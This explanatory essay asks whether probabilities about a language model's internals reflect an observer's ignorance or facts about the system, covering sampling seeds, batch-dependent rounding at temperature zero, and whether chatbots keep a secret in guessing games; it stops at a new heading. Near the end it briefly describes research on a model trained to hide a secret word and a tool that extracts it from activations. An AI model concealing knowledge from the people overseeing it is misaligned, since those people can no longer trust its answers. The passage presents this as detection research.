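# Whether uncertainty about a neural network's internals lies in the observer or in the system

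## What a probability about a network's internals can mean

A neural network is a computer program, such as a chatbot or an image classifier, that learns its task from examples. Engineers choose its structure, and an automatic training procedure adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody writes down the rules the program ends up following, so researchers in the field of interpretability try to recover them from those numbers. These researchers often attach probabilities to their findings, for example that a chatbot treats a sentence as true with probability 0.9, or that some group of its components is probably the part that does addition.

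It is often unclear whether a probability about a network's internals expresses what researchers don't yet know or describes the network itself. It could describe the network in several ways, and a probability of 0.9 can be right under one interpretation and wrong under another.

### Inside a forward pass

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights (the numbers adjusted in training), adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum. The results are the layer's activations for that input, and they go to the next layer. One run through the network from input to output is called a forward pass.

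Suppose a single unit receives the numbers 3 and 2 and has the weights 0.5 and −1. The sum is 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 2 = −0.5. A common rule turns negative sums into zero, so the activation is 0. If the first number were 6 instead of 3, the sum and the activation would both be 1. A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, has billions of weights and some more elaborate steps, and its final layer gives a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Because every step is still arithmetic, the same weights and input produce the same activations and final probabilities.

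In practice, a run can also depend on the random seed and the order of arithmetic. A chatbot's software usually picks the next word by a random draw after the forward pass, and the seed is the number that starts off the computer's random draws. Computer chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits. The complete state of a run is everything that determines it: the weights, the input, the activations, the random seed and the order of arithmetic.

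Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the field's researchers have unusual access to what they study. They can read any number in the network exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any value in mid-run. A biologist with the same access would know every reaction in every cell. Yet the researchers still do not understand how the network does what it does, because reading the numbers does not reveal the variables that would explain it. Researchers call these variables features, and have to propose them and test the proposals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the network's own structure contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour. If that is right, most of the remaining uncertainty is ignorance of an existing fact. But this is a philosophical thesis, and a number that looks like a measure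 of uncertainty could describe something else.

### Five readings of one number

Someone tosses a coin, covers it with a cup and asks for the probability of heads. The coin has already landed, so an answer of 0.5 describes the observer's ignorance, and lifting the cup would change it to 0 or 1. On this epistemic reading, a probability expresses what an observer does not know about a fact that the system's complete state determines.

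Represented uncertainty is a definite internal state whose content is a probability distribution over states of the world. For example, if a forecaster writes "rain tomorrow: 0.7" on a slip of paper, the writing itself is definite, and the uncertainty is in what it means. Similarly, when a network gives some next word a probability of 0.7, that number is stored in the computer's memory as definitely as any other.

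A coin toss that hasn't happened yet is an open event. The step that decides the result is still to come, so there is no hidden fact about it. This is the clearest case for an ontological reading, on which the probability describes something unsettled in the system itself.

When researchers find that a component matters for 70% of prompts (a prompt is the text a user types in), they may be reporting a frequency across inputs, where the component either matters or doesn't on each run. Similarly, if 70 of 100 coins land heads, the figure 0.7 is exact, but it describes the hundred coins together, since each coin shows either heads or tails.

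The last case is conceptual indeterminacy, where all the facts are known but the concept allows more than one answer. If someone removes sand from a heap grain by grain, at some stage people who have counted every grain will still not know whether to call it a heap, and counting again will not help them. "Believes" and "intends" might be indeterminate in this way when people apply them to a network.

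### A test for telling the readings apart

We can find out which reading fits a given probability by asking whether the complete state settles the property in question, then who lacks the answer and what would remove the uncertainty.

| Reading | Example | Does the complete state settle it? | Who lacks the answer? | What would remove the uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observer's ignorance | Coin under a cup | Yes | The observer | Lifting the cup |
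| Represented uncertainty | Forecaster's slip | It settles the number on the slip, but not the weather | The forecaster | News about the weather |
| Open event | Coin not yet tossed | No | Everyone | The toss |
| Frequency across inputs | Bag of coins | Yes, for every coin | Nobody who has looked at the coins | Saying which coin is meant |
| Conceptual indeterminacy | Borderline heap | It settles the grains, but not the verdict | Nobody, on most theories | A sharper definition |

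A single probability can mix several of these. List and Pivato (2015), in *Emergent Chance*, give the example of a recorded football match. A viewer who has seen the first half may give the favoured team a 2/3 probability of winning, though the match ended long ago. Complete information about the history of football would turn that 2/3 into 0 or 1, but would leave the result of tomorrow's match uncertain. In their formal test, h is the full history up to the present, and a probability Pr(E) strictly between 0 and 1 for an event E is purely epistemic if Pr(E | h) is 0 or 1. For a network, the complete state takes the place of h.

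A second formal tool comes from physics. Quantum theory describes a system by a quantum state, ψ, and calculates the probabilities of measurement results from it. Physicists have long argued over whether ψ is part of reality or a summary of what somebody knows. Harrigan and Spekkens (2007), in *Einstein, incompleteness, and the epistemic view of quantum states*, made the question precise. Let λ be the complete specification of the system's properties. A person who knows only ψ has a probability distribution over the possible λ, written p(λ|ψ). Then ψ belongs to the system if, for any two different quantum states ψ and φ,

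p(λ|ψ) × p(λ|φ) = 0 for every λ,

so that no complete state is compatible with both. If some λ is compatible with both, ψ expresses knowledge. As Harrigan and Spekkens put it, ψ is real if and only if "a variation of ψ implies a variation of reality".

The same criterion works on the coin under the cup. Anna has seen nothing and says 0.5, while Ben caught a glimpse and says 0.9. Both probabilities fit the same coin, so they describe Anna and Ben, whereas "heads up" and "tails up" describe the coin because they can't both be true of it. In a network, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from the activations. The probe calculates its output, such as 0.9, from those activations, and the same probe can give a different output only if the activations are different, so the output is a property of the system. The claim "there is a 0.9 probability that the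 network represents this sentence as true" describes the observer, because a colleague with other evidence could say 0.6 about the same network in the same state.

An incomplete description can still state a property of the system rather than an observer's knowledge of it. In the de Broglie–Bohm version of quantum theory, ψ is real but leaves out the positions of the particles. Likewise, "this activation is 3.1" is a fact about the network, even though it leaves out almost everything about a run. Harrigan and Spekkens prove that a description of an observer's knowledge must be incomplete, but the converse does not hold.

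Their examples also show why counting outcomes cannot settle whether a probability reflects chance or ignorance. They compare models of the simplest quantum system, one with two distinguishable states. In a model by Beltrametti and Bugajski, the complete state is just the quantum state, which corresponds to a direction λ in space. A measurement corresponds to another direction φ, and the probability of a positive result is ½(1 + φ·λ), where φ·λ runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. Between those extremes, the outcome is a matter of objective chance. A model by Bell and Mermin adds a second, hidden direction that fixes every outcome. Averaging over that unknown direction gives ½(1 + φ·λ) again. The same statistics therefore come from chance in the first model and from ignorance in the second, and the models differ only in what the complete state contains. Physicists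 have to argue about what that state contains, but engineers can list its contents for a network.

The criterion has two weaknesses outside physics. First, whether a frequency passes depends on what one counts as the system. A single coin lying heads up could have come from a bag with 70 heads or one with 30, but the whole bag has only one proportion of heads. Second, two people may describe the same grains as "a heap" and "not a heap" without either of them missing any information. Their disagreement would be classed as a matter of knowledge under this criterion, so one also has to ask who lacks the answer.

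### Belief, frequency and propensity

The mathematics of probability is compatible with each reading. Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms require that probabilities are never negative, that the whole set of possibilities has probability 1, and that the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up. The proportions of different coins in a bag obey these rules, and so do a sensible person's expectations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), the word "probability" covers broadly three concepts: how strongly a body of evidence supports a claim, how confident a person is in a claim, and a physical feature of systems that does not depend on what anyone thinks.

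De Finetti's classic analysis explains degrees of confidence, or credences, in terms of bets. Your credence in rain is 0.7 if you would buy or sell, for 70 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if it rains. The axioms of probability then work as rules of consistency. For example, someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would pay $1.20 for a pair of bets that always returns a dollar.

Frequentists identify a probability with a proportion of actual cases. This makes probabilities easy to find but gives odd results for single events, since a coin tossed exactly once has a heads frequency of 0 or 1 whatever its bias. The proportion also depends on the comparison class. In the encyclopedia's example, a man's probability of living to 80 is one figure if he is compared with other males and another if he is compared with other non-smokers. Interpretability has the same problem, because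 a success rate over prompts depends on which prompts the researchers chose.

The third family treats probability as a propensity, the strength of a situation's tendency to produce a result. This suits the coin that nobody has tossed. The philosopher David Lewis linked propensities and other objective chances to credence, or degree of belief, in his Principal Principle. Under this principle, someone who knows that the chance of an event is x, and has no inside information about the outcome, should believe in the event to degree x. A similar rule covers trusted experts. If a forecaster you rely on gives rain a probability of 0.1, you adopt 0.1 as your credence, and the number then means something different from what it meant in the forecast. A network's output of 0.7 is a fact about the network whether or not anyone adopts it as a credence.

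### Whether a deterministic system can have chances

If a forward pass has only one possible result, it may seem that no objective chance can exist inside it. Lewis and Karl Popper both thought so about deterministic systems in general, but neither gave much of an argument. Loewer (2001), in *Determinism and Chance*, supplies one for them. Deterministic laws and the initial conditions together entail all the facts, so anyone who knew both would know everything, and a probability could measure only ignorance. Schaffer, in *Deterministic Chance?*, reaches the same conclusion from the connections that chance has with belief, possibility, time, laws and causes. The connection with belief, for example, is that an agent who learns that the chance of E is p should believe E to degree p, whatever else the agent knows about the past. In a deterministic world, full knowledge of the past leaves only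 one possible future, so an agent with that knowledge must believe E to degree 0 or 1, and p must also be 0 or 1.

Loewer thinks this account is incomplete. Physicists explain why ice melts in warm water by saying that melting is overwhelmingly probable given the possible arrangements of the molecules. If that probability is only somebody's degree of belief, it is hard to see how it explains why the ice melts.

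List and Pivato argue that chance belongs to a level of description. In their example, a system's state is a real number, and the system has five possible histories, none of which branches. They then round every state to the nearest whole number. The five rounded histories are identical up to the ninth time step and diverge afterwards, so the rounded past leaves several futures open and real chances can exist at that level. They consider it a category mistake to object that the exact number already decides the outcome, because this brings a lower-level fact into a higher-level description. Philosophers remain divided over such chances. Emery, in *Compatibilism about Chance and Determinism*, grants that intuition goes against them, but finds the argument from their role in scientific explanation the most promising one in their favour.

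The dispute matters less for networks than it might seem, because both camps agree that every activation has a chance of 0 or 1 given the complete state. Defenders of deterministic chance would add other chances only for descriptions that leave something out, such as the random seed. Anyone who says that a network is "really" chancy inside therefore needs to specify the level at which the chance exists.

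### Whether vagueness is a kind of ignorance

Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, starts the heap puzzle from the obvious truth that a million grains, suitably arranged, make a heap. If "heap" has no sharp boundary, so that removing one grain never makes the difference, then a single grain is also a heap. Philosophers disagree about where this argument goes wrong.

Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that there is an exact number of grains at which a heap begins, but that nobody can know it. The number depends on how a very large number of speakers use the word, so even a correct guess would be right only by luck. Supervaluationists hold that "heap" is indeterminate between many precise meanings, and that a statement is true if it is true on all the admissible ones. For a borderline case, "This is a heap or it is not" is then true, although neither half is. Others assign degrees of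 truth between 0 and 1, which look like probabilities but follow different rules. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, if "Donald is bald" is true to degree 0.5, the usual rules for degrees of truth also give 0.5 to "Donald is bald and Donald is not bald". The probability of that sentence would have to be 0. So "0.5 a heap" should not be used as a probability in a calculation.

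A minority of philosophers hold that the world itself can be vague. In 1978 Gareth Evans offered a short proof against this view. Suppose it is vague whether a is the same object as b. Object a is definitely the same object as a. If a and b are one object, then b also has the property of being definitely the same object as a, so the matter was never vague. Logicians have since challenged the steps of the proof, and some philosophers defend indeterminacy in reality, with quantum mechanics as one possible case. A network's weights are a poor candidate for such indeterminacy, since each one is an exact number in a file.

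If the epistemicists are right, the fifth reading reduces to the first, and a borderline case of "belief" in a network is just something nobody knows. This ignorance is unusual because no measurement would remove it, whether of the grains in a heap or the activations in a network. Researchers can get an answer by adopting a sharper definition, but to some extent they will then have answered a different question. They could also give up too early on a question that does have an answer. An anatomist can find where a snake's tail begins by following the body down to where the ribs end, though most people assume there is no answer, and some questions about networks may be similar.

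### Why "aleatoric" and "epistemic" do not settle the matter

Machine learning divides uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic, but both kinds are about the thing being predicted, which is a fact in the world outside the network. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2026) gives the usual definitions. Let x be an input and y the thing to predict, and suppose that the world produces y from x with probabilities p(y|x). Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in p(y|x) itself, which more data cannot reduce. Epistemic uncertainty arises because p(y|x) is unknown and the model has to estimate it.

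A common way to measure them is to train several networks and split the variance of their combined prediction ŷ in two:

Var(ŷ|x) = E_θ[Var(ŷ|x,θ)] + Var_θ(E[ŷ|x,θ])

Here θ stands for one network's weights. The first term on the right is the average spread that the networks predict, and it counts as aleatoric. The second is the disagreement between their central predictions, and it counts as epistemic. Suppose that two networks value a house at $200,000 and $220,000, each with a predicted standard deviation of $10,000. Both terms then equal 10,000 squared. An engineer who knew every weight and activation of both networks would get the same figures. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore well above zero even when the engineer knows everything about the networks' internals.

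Some of the confusion comes from the word "parameters", another name for weights. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, notes that epistemic uncertainty in the field usually means uncertainty in the model's parameters after training, which more training data would reduce. This is uncertainty about which weights would describe the world best. The trained weights themselves are known exactly, although the phrase "uncertainty in the model's parameters" can suggest otherwise.

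The border between the two terms also moves with the analyst's choices. A die roll is aleatoric for someone who models only the faces and predictable for someone with enough microscopic information, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes, although it adds that fundamental physics may set a limit to this. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and calls the distinction "a modeling decision about where to stop refining". (That paper also has a third category, "ontological" uncertainty, by which it means doubt about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables. This has nothing to do with the ontological reading of a probability.)

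The division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not cover every case. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves this with a hidden bit that fully determines the label y. No amount of data from the setting in which the model operates reveals the bit, but one observation of another kind does. The uncertainty is not aleatoric, because there is no noise, and it is not epistemic in the reducible sense, because more of the usual data will not shrink it. Whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on which observations one allows. Anyone who has a network's weights can observe every activation and still be unsure what the activations mean.

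## The next word: randomness in sampling and in the hardware

The simplest case is the next word of a chatbot's answer, because the software calculates a probability for every candidate and anyone can see which word comes out. A chatbot's answers vary partly because the software draws each word at random and partly because the hardware rounds numbers.

### From activations to a word

Language models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and they produce one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the arithmetic. After its last layer, the model holds a list of activations, h, for the final position in the text so far. For each token i in the vocabulary it also has a list of weights, w_i, and a constant, b_i, both learned in training. The token's score, or logit, is

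z_i = w_i · h + b_i

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If h is (1, 0.5), w_i is (1.5, 1) and b_i is 0, the logit is 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.

Logits can be negative, and they have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting outside the network's weights. A low temperature widens the differences between the logits, which makes the most likely token even more likely, while a high temperature makes the probabilities more even.

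Suppose the text so far is "The weather tomorrow will be" and the vocabulary has only three words, with a logit of 2 for "sunny" and logits of 1 and 0 for the other two. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials of the logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probability of "sunny" is 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665. At a temperature of 0.5, every logit doubles before the exponential is taken, and the probability of "sunny" rises to 0.867.

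| Next word | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Range of u at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 | Range of u at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2 | 0.665 | 0 to 0.665 | 0.867 | 0 to 0.867 |
| rainy | 1 | 0.245 | 0.665 to 0.910 | 0.117 | 0.867 to 0.984 |
| cold | 0 | 0.090 | 0.910 to 1 | 0.016 | 0.984 to 1 |

The software then draws a number u between 0 and 1 and looks up the range it falls in. If u is 0.70, the next word is "rainy" at a temperature of 1 and "sunny" at 0.5. The software adds the word to the text and runs the model again, so a different word changes the input to every later step.

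The three probabilities exist before the draw and are as definite as any other numbers in memory. (Some researchers also treat such numbers as the model's confidence in a claim, which takes a further argument.) But the next word depends on the software's draw, and nothing in the weights, the text or the activations determines the result.

A standard forward pass applies the same layers in the same order every time, as Hydari and Iqbal point out, so the network itself does not try out lines of thought at random. Some training methods switch off activations at random, but engineers normally disable this when the model is in use. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer also sample it token by token, so two chains of reasoning may differ only because of the random draws.

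### What the seed settles

The number u rarely comes from physical randomness. It usually comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed procedure that always calculates the same random-looking sequence from the same seed. Hydari and Iqbal demonstrate this by giving two copies of GPT-2, a small older language model, the same prompt and seed. Each copy samples from the 50 most probable tokens at every step, and the two write identical text when run with matching software on an ordinary processor. SGLang, a program for running language models, accepts a separate seed for each request to make sampling repeatable, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

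Someone who knows the seed and the probabilities can therefore work out the next word in advance, so it is unclear whether the 0.245 for "rainy" still describes a chance.

One answer is that the probability describes only ignorance, as with the coin under the cup, because the complete state includes the seed. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) takes a similar view of networks in general in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, arguing that their indeterminism is only apparent. He compares them to the weather, which follows fixed laws but is hard to predict because small differences grow.

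The other answer is that the seed is not part of the model. The weights, the text and the temperature leave three continuations open, so "rainy" has a real chance of 0.245 at that level of description, in the sense that List and Pivato defend. This answer has an explanatory advantage similar to the one Loewer found for melting ice. Over 10,000 different seeds, the model would produce "rainy" about 2,450 times at a temperature of 1 and about 1,170 times at 0.5. The logits and the temperature explain this drop better than a list of the seeds, which would not explain it at all.

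Counting answers can't decide between the two views, because both predict the same counts. Which view fits a particular run depends on when the seed is created. If a user sets the seed to 42 before sending the prompt, the seed already determines the word before the draw, and anyone can calculate it. The probability for that run measures ignorance. If the software instead takes a fresh seed from physical noise in the hardware at the moment of the draw, even a perfect copy of the computer's memory from a second earlier would not reveal the word. The computer's earlier state leaves the word open, though physicists may disagree about whether the noise itself was determined. In both cases, the model assigns 0.245 to "rainy".

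So a claim about chance is incomplete without a statement of what is held constant. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) write a model's output as a function of the prompt, the seed, the model, the deployment (the chips and software that run it), some fixed settings, and the state of the batch, which includes the other requests the server is handling at the same time. With all of these fixed, only one output is possible. If the seed is not fixed, the outputs follow the softmax probabilities. If the state of the batch is not fixed, the outputs can also vary, but no formula gives their probabilities in advance.

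### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero the softmax formula would divide by zero, so the software skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest logit. In practice, the same prompt still often gives different answers, even though the seed no longer matters and the answer should always be the same.

Rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which its numbers are added. Computers store most of a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. But if the computer first adds the two 4s and then adds the 8 to 1000, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010.

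The best-known account of how this affects chatbots is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Some operations on a graphics chip work on many parts of a sum at once and add them in whatever order they finish. This had been the usual explanation for varying outputs, but a language model's forward pass normally contains no such operations. When the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

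The lab found that the cause was how servers group requests. To use its chips efficiently, a server collects requests from many users into a batch and processes them together. When the batch is large, each of the chip's cores can add up a whole sum by itself. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software divides each sum among several cores and then combines the partial results. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service. The server is deterministic in the sense that the same set of requests gives the same results, but each user sees only their own request.

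To measure the effect, the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

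The lab fixed this by rewriting the operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. All 1,000 answers were then identical, but the new software was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the new software.

Rounding also matters above temperature zero, because it shifts the probabilities, as *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes. In the weather example, if u is 0.6645 and a different batch moves the boundary between "sunny" and "rainy" from 0.665 to 0.664, the word changes even though the seed is the same. A fixed seed therefore guarantees a repeatable answer only if the arithmetic is repeatable too.

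### How often rounding changes the answer

Later measurements show that rounding rarely changes a token, and only when two tokens are almost tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared a small model's top choice at 32,640 steps when the model processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The choice changed at 62 steps, or 0.19%, and in all 62 cases the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found changes at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps in larger models.

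Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also varied the precision of the numbers. On one chip, 320 tokens changed when the format kept 7 binary digits after the leading one, 45 changed with 10 digits, and none with 23. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced the same statistics, which suggests that the software added numbers in the same order for all three. These results suggest that rounding produces a handful of fixed alternatives rather than the small random variations Havlík describes. They also limit the comparison with the weather, because rounding has little effect on a single step unless two tokens are nearly tied, and two answers can drift far apart only after a first token changes.

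A long answer has many steps, so rare changes add up. After ordinary training on school maths problems, 53.8% of the model's answers to 256 questions differed somewhere between the two conditions. Many such differences are only in wording. When Xin and colleagues changed only the load on a server, the final answer changed on 33 of 1,319 problems from the same collection, or 2.5%.

The cause of variation is harder to find in commercial services. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, sent identical requests to 14 commercial deployments at a requested temperature of zero. Each of 70 prompts went out five times a day on two days, and every deployment gave differing outputs for at least one prompt. But eight deployments rejected the temperature setting, and Google's four accepted it but ignored it. Google Cloud's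 *Gemini 3.6 Flash* documents this for one of the two Google models involved. Ordinary sampling may therefore explain much of the variation. Only Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at zero. On the first day, its output varied on 31 of the 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service and on 2 through Amazon's.

Suzuki, whose employer sells a deterministic system, also ran a controlled test on a single server. An open model received the same prompts from eight senders at once. With batch invariance on, all 350 outputs were identical. With it off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts, though the required verdict (such as "Satisfied") changed on only 5.

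### Model, server and missing records

The model contributes to the variation in its answers through its list of probabilities. Above temperature zero, that list and the temperature produce most of the variation. At zero, the model still determines how often two tokens are nearly tied. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained their model to avoid narrow gaps between the top two tokens, and the share of answers that differed fell from 53.8% to 38.1%. Accuracy also fell, by 2.9 percentage points. The remaining changes happened at gaps of the same typical size as before, because training had not affected the rounding.

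Suzuki's controlled test is good evidence that the rounding is a property of the serving system, since changing one server setting changed the results while the weights and prompts stayed the same. On 650 items with identical prompts, switching to a different type of chip also changed 30 verdicts, but a second chip of the new type reproduced the first one's results exactly. Operators can remove the batch effect if they accept some delay, and that delay has shrunk. LMSYS reported an average slowdown of about 34% in 2025, while Xin and colleagues needed 4% to 17% more time per token in 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built batch invariance into its own software with minimal loss of speed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

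In a few cases, the hardware itself makes results vary unpredictably. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that one compressed version of a model gave different results on repeated runs under identical conditions. The software used an operation that adds partial sums in the order they finish, which depends on small timing differences within the chip. The variation disappeared with a different version of the operation.

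Everything else that Cankaya tested repeated exactly when the chip type, software and batch size were the same. The contents of the other requests in the batch made no difference. Most of these conditions stay fixed while a server runs, so the only missing record is the batch size, one whole number for each forward pass. For a user who doesn't have that number, variation at temperature zero is mostly a matter of ignorance, because the server's state determines the answer and could be logged.

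A busy server may need a fuller log. Even with batch invariance on, Suzuki found that outputs changed on 114 to 122 of 776 items when the server processed eight at a time and had to split long prompts, because where it split them depended on the other requests present. Customers of a commercial service usually have no log. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same verdict in all five runs on a given day, but one or two verdicts changed overnight under the same model name. Outsiders could not tell whether Google had changed the model, the hardware or only the load.

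## A secret number that the model never chose

In 20 Questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. When a chatbot writes that it has thought of an object, the guesser will assume that its choice is a hidden fact, like the coin under the cup. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that the chatbot makes up each answer on the spot to fit its earlier answers, rather than picking an object and keeping to it.

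Shanahan and colleagues propose a check for chatbots with a button that regenerates the last reply. Suppose a chatbot says it has thought of an object, and the guesser gives up after several questions and asks what it is. The chatbot writes "a violin", which fits all its answers. The guesser presses the button and gets "a guitar", which also fits. A player who had settled on a violin at the start would have no reason to name anything else, so the object seems to be chosen only when the final reply is sampled. Shanahan and colleagues describe the objects that fit all the answers so far as existing "in superposition", a term from quantum physics. Each further answer rules out some of them.

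Getting the same object every time doesn't show that the chatbot had chosen it earlier in the game. If the software always takes the most probable token, the chatbot will name the same object however often the guesser presses the button, even though different earlier questions might have led it to another. To find out whether an object exists during the game, we need to know where a chatbot could store one.

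### Where a chatbot could keep a secret

*Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) examines where a secret number could be stored. The model's weights are the same for every user and do not change during a conversation. At each turn, the software feeds the model the whole conversation again, along with some operator instructions. The user would be able to see a secret written into the conversation. Some products also store facts about users between chats, but users can inspect these.

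The chips also hold intermediate results for every token in a key–value cache. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that these results follow from the tokens and the weights, because a random draw affects them only through the token it picks. They conclude that if a model "decides" on a number without writing it, the decision leaves no trace in the hardware. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because a choice that follows from the text could show up in the cached results, and the model would arrive at it again whenever it processed the same text. But the cache cannot hold a random choice that never became a token.

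That leaves the hidden reasoning that some models write before they reply, which users see at most in summary. A model could write its secret number there, but many services delete this text after each turn, so the number is gone before the next question.

### An impossibility theorem with a gap

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, turn this into a theorem. In Hangman, the host picks a secret word and shows where each guessed letter occurs in it. A "public-only chat agent" is a host whose replies depend only on the visible conversation:

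y_t ~ π(· | H_{t−1}, x_t)

Here x_t is the user's latest message, H_{t−1} is the conversation before it, and y_t is the reply, which the software draws from the probabilities π. For each possible secret s, the rules of the game determine the correct reply, R(s, H_{t−1}, x_t).

Baldelli and colleagues want a host to meet two conditions. "Hidden-state consistency" means that every reply is correct for the same fixed secret. "Public underdetermination" means that the conversation remains compatible with at least one other secret until the rules reveal the answer. According to the theorem, no public-only agent can guarantee both.

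To prove this, suppose the conversation so far fits both "house" and "mouse", and the user guesses the letter H. The host must show an H if the secret is "house" and say there is none if it is "mouse". But the host has only the conversation to go on, so the probability of each reply is the same whichever word is the secret. The host therefore cannot guarantee the correct reply in both cases.

However, a host could have weights that always make it play as if the word were "mouse". Its replies depend only on the visible conversation and are always correct for "mouse", so it satisfies hidden-state consistency. Until the letters give the word away, the conversation also fits "house", so it satisfies public underdetermination. This host meets both definitions, but the theorem rules it out. The proof requires the host to be right whichever of the two words is the secret, while the definition of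 hidden-state consistency requires only some fixed secret, which for this host is always "mouse".

The theorem does hold if the secret can vary. Suppose the secret is drawn at random and two words are still possible given the conversation. The host's reply depends only on the conversation and on fresh randomness, so it can't depend on which word was drawn. If "house" and "mouse" are equally likely, the host will be right about whether the word has an H at most half the time.

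The draw must also leave no trace in the conversation. A host could open with one of a thousand differently worded greetings, chosen by ordinary sampling, and derive its word from the exact wording by a fixed rule. Sampling the greeting would then also pick the word, and the host could derive it again at every turn. Shanahan and colleagues mention a similar trick, in which the chatbot records the object in the visible dialogue in code. An agent without private memory therefore cannot keep to a secret that was chosen at random and left no trace in the transcript, but it can keep to one that its weights and the transcript determine. Anyone with the weights could calculate such a secret, so a guesser's uncertainty about it would be ignorance of a fact.

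### Whether real models keep to a word

The theorem leaves this possibility open, so only experiments can show whether ordinary models use it. Baldelli and colleagues had a program play four turns of Hangman against a model, then made several copies of the conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular word. The five words they tested all fitted the game so far, and one was the revealed word. The model passed if it answered yes to the revealed word and no to the other four, and had not given the word away earlier. They ran this test 50 times for each model and type of memory, at a temperature of 0.3.

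| What the model sees besides the conversation | GPT-OSS 20B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| Notes from four existing memory systems (range) | 0–6% | 6–14% | 2–6% | 2–8% |
| All its earlier hidden reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| Private notes that it can rewrite when it decides to | 50% | 72% | 12% | 78% |
| Private notes that the software has it rewrite every turn | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

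A host that answered the five questions independently, with the same chance of a yes each time, would pass at most about 8% of the time. The results without private memory are close to that. The existing memory systems did not help, because they store what the user and the model have said, which never included the secret. Baldelli and colleagues also tried two, six and eight turns before the copies with one model, and the results changed little.

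When asked to reveal its secret, GPT-OSS 120B most often wrote "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS model most often wrote "python". This makes them somewhat like the host that always plays "mouse", but the low scores show that the models did not consistently answer as if their most common word were the secret.

The item a model names as its secret can change even when there is no randomness in its replies. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models to secretly select one of ten numbers or objects, then answer questions about it at a temperature of zero. After every turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation which item it had selected. GPT-4o's answer changed on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects, and at least once in every game. It changed because every question adds to the text from which the model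 calculates its answer. Luo and colleagues call the probabilities of these answers the model's "belief state", but they measure what the model would say if asked, which it may not have stored.

Training can make the named item more nearly fixed. When Luo and colleagues trained a smaller model to keep its answer probabilities close to those at the start of the game, the item changed on 14% of turns, down from 37%. Other researchers have built something similar to the "mouse" host. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model trained on conversations in which it hints at one secret word, such as "gold", and refuses to reveal it. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes a tool meant to identify such words from a model's activations. It finds the ten most similar activations in a database and the texts they came from, and a language model guesses the word from what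 those texts have in common. If the tool gave "gold" a probability of 0.6, that number would reflect the observer's ignorance, because training had already put the word into the weights.

### Playing without a number

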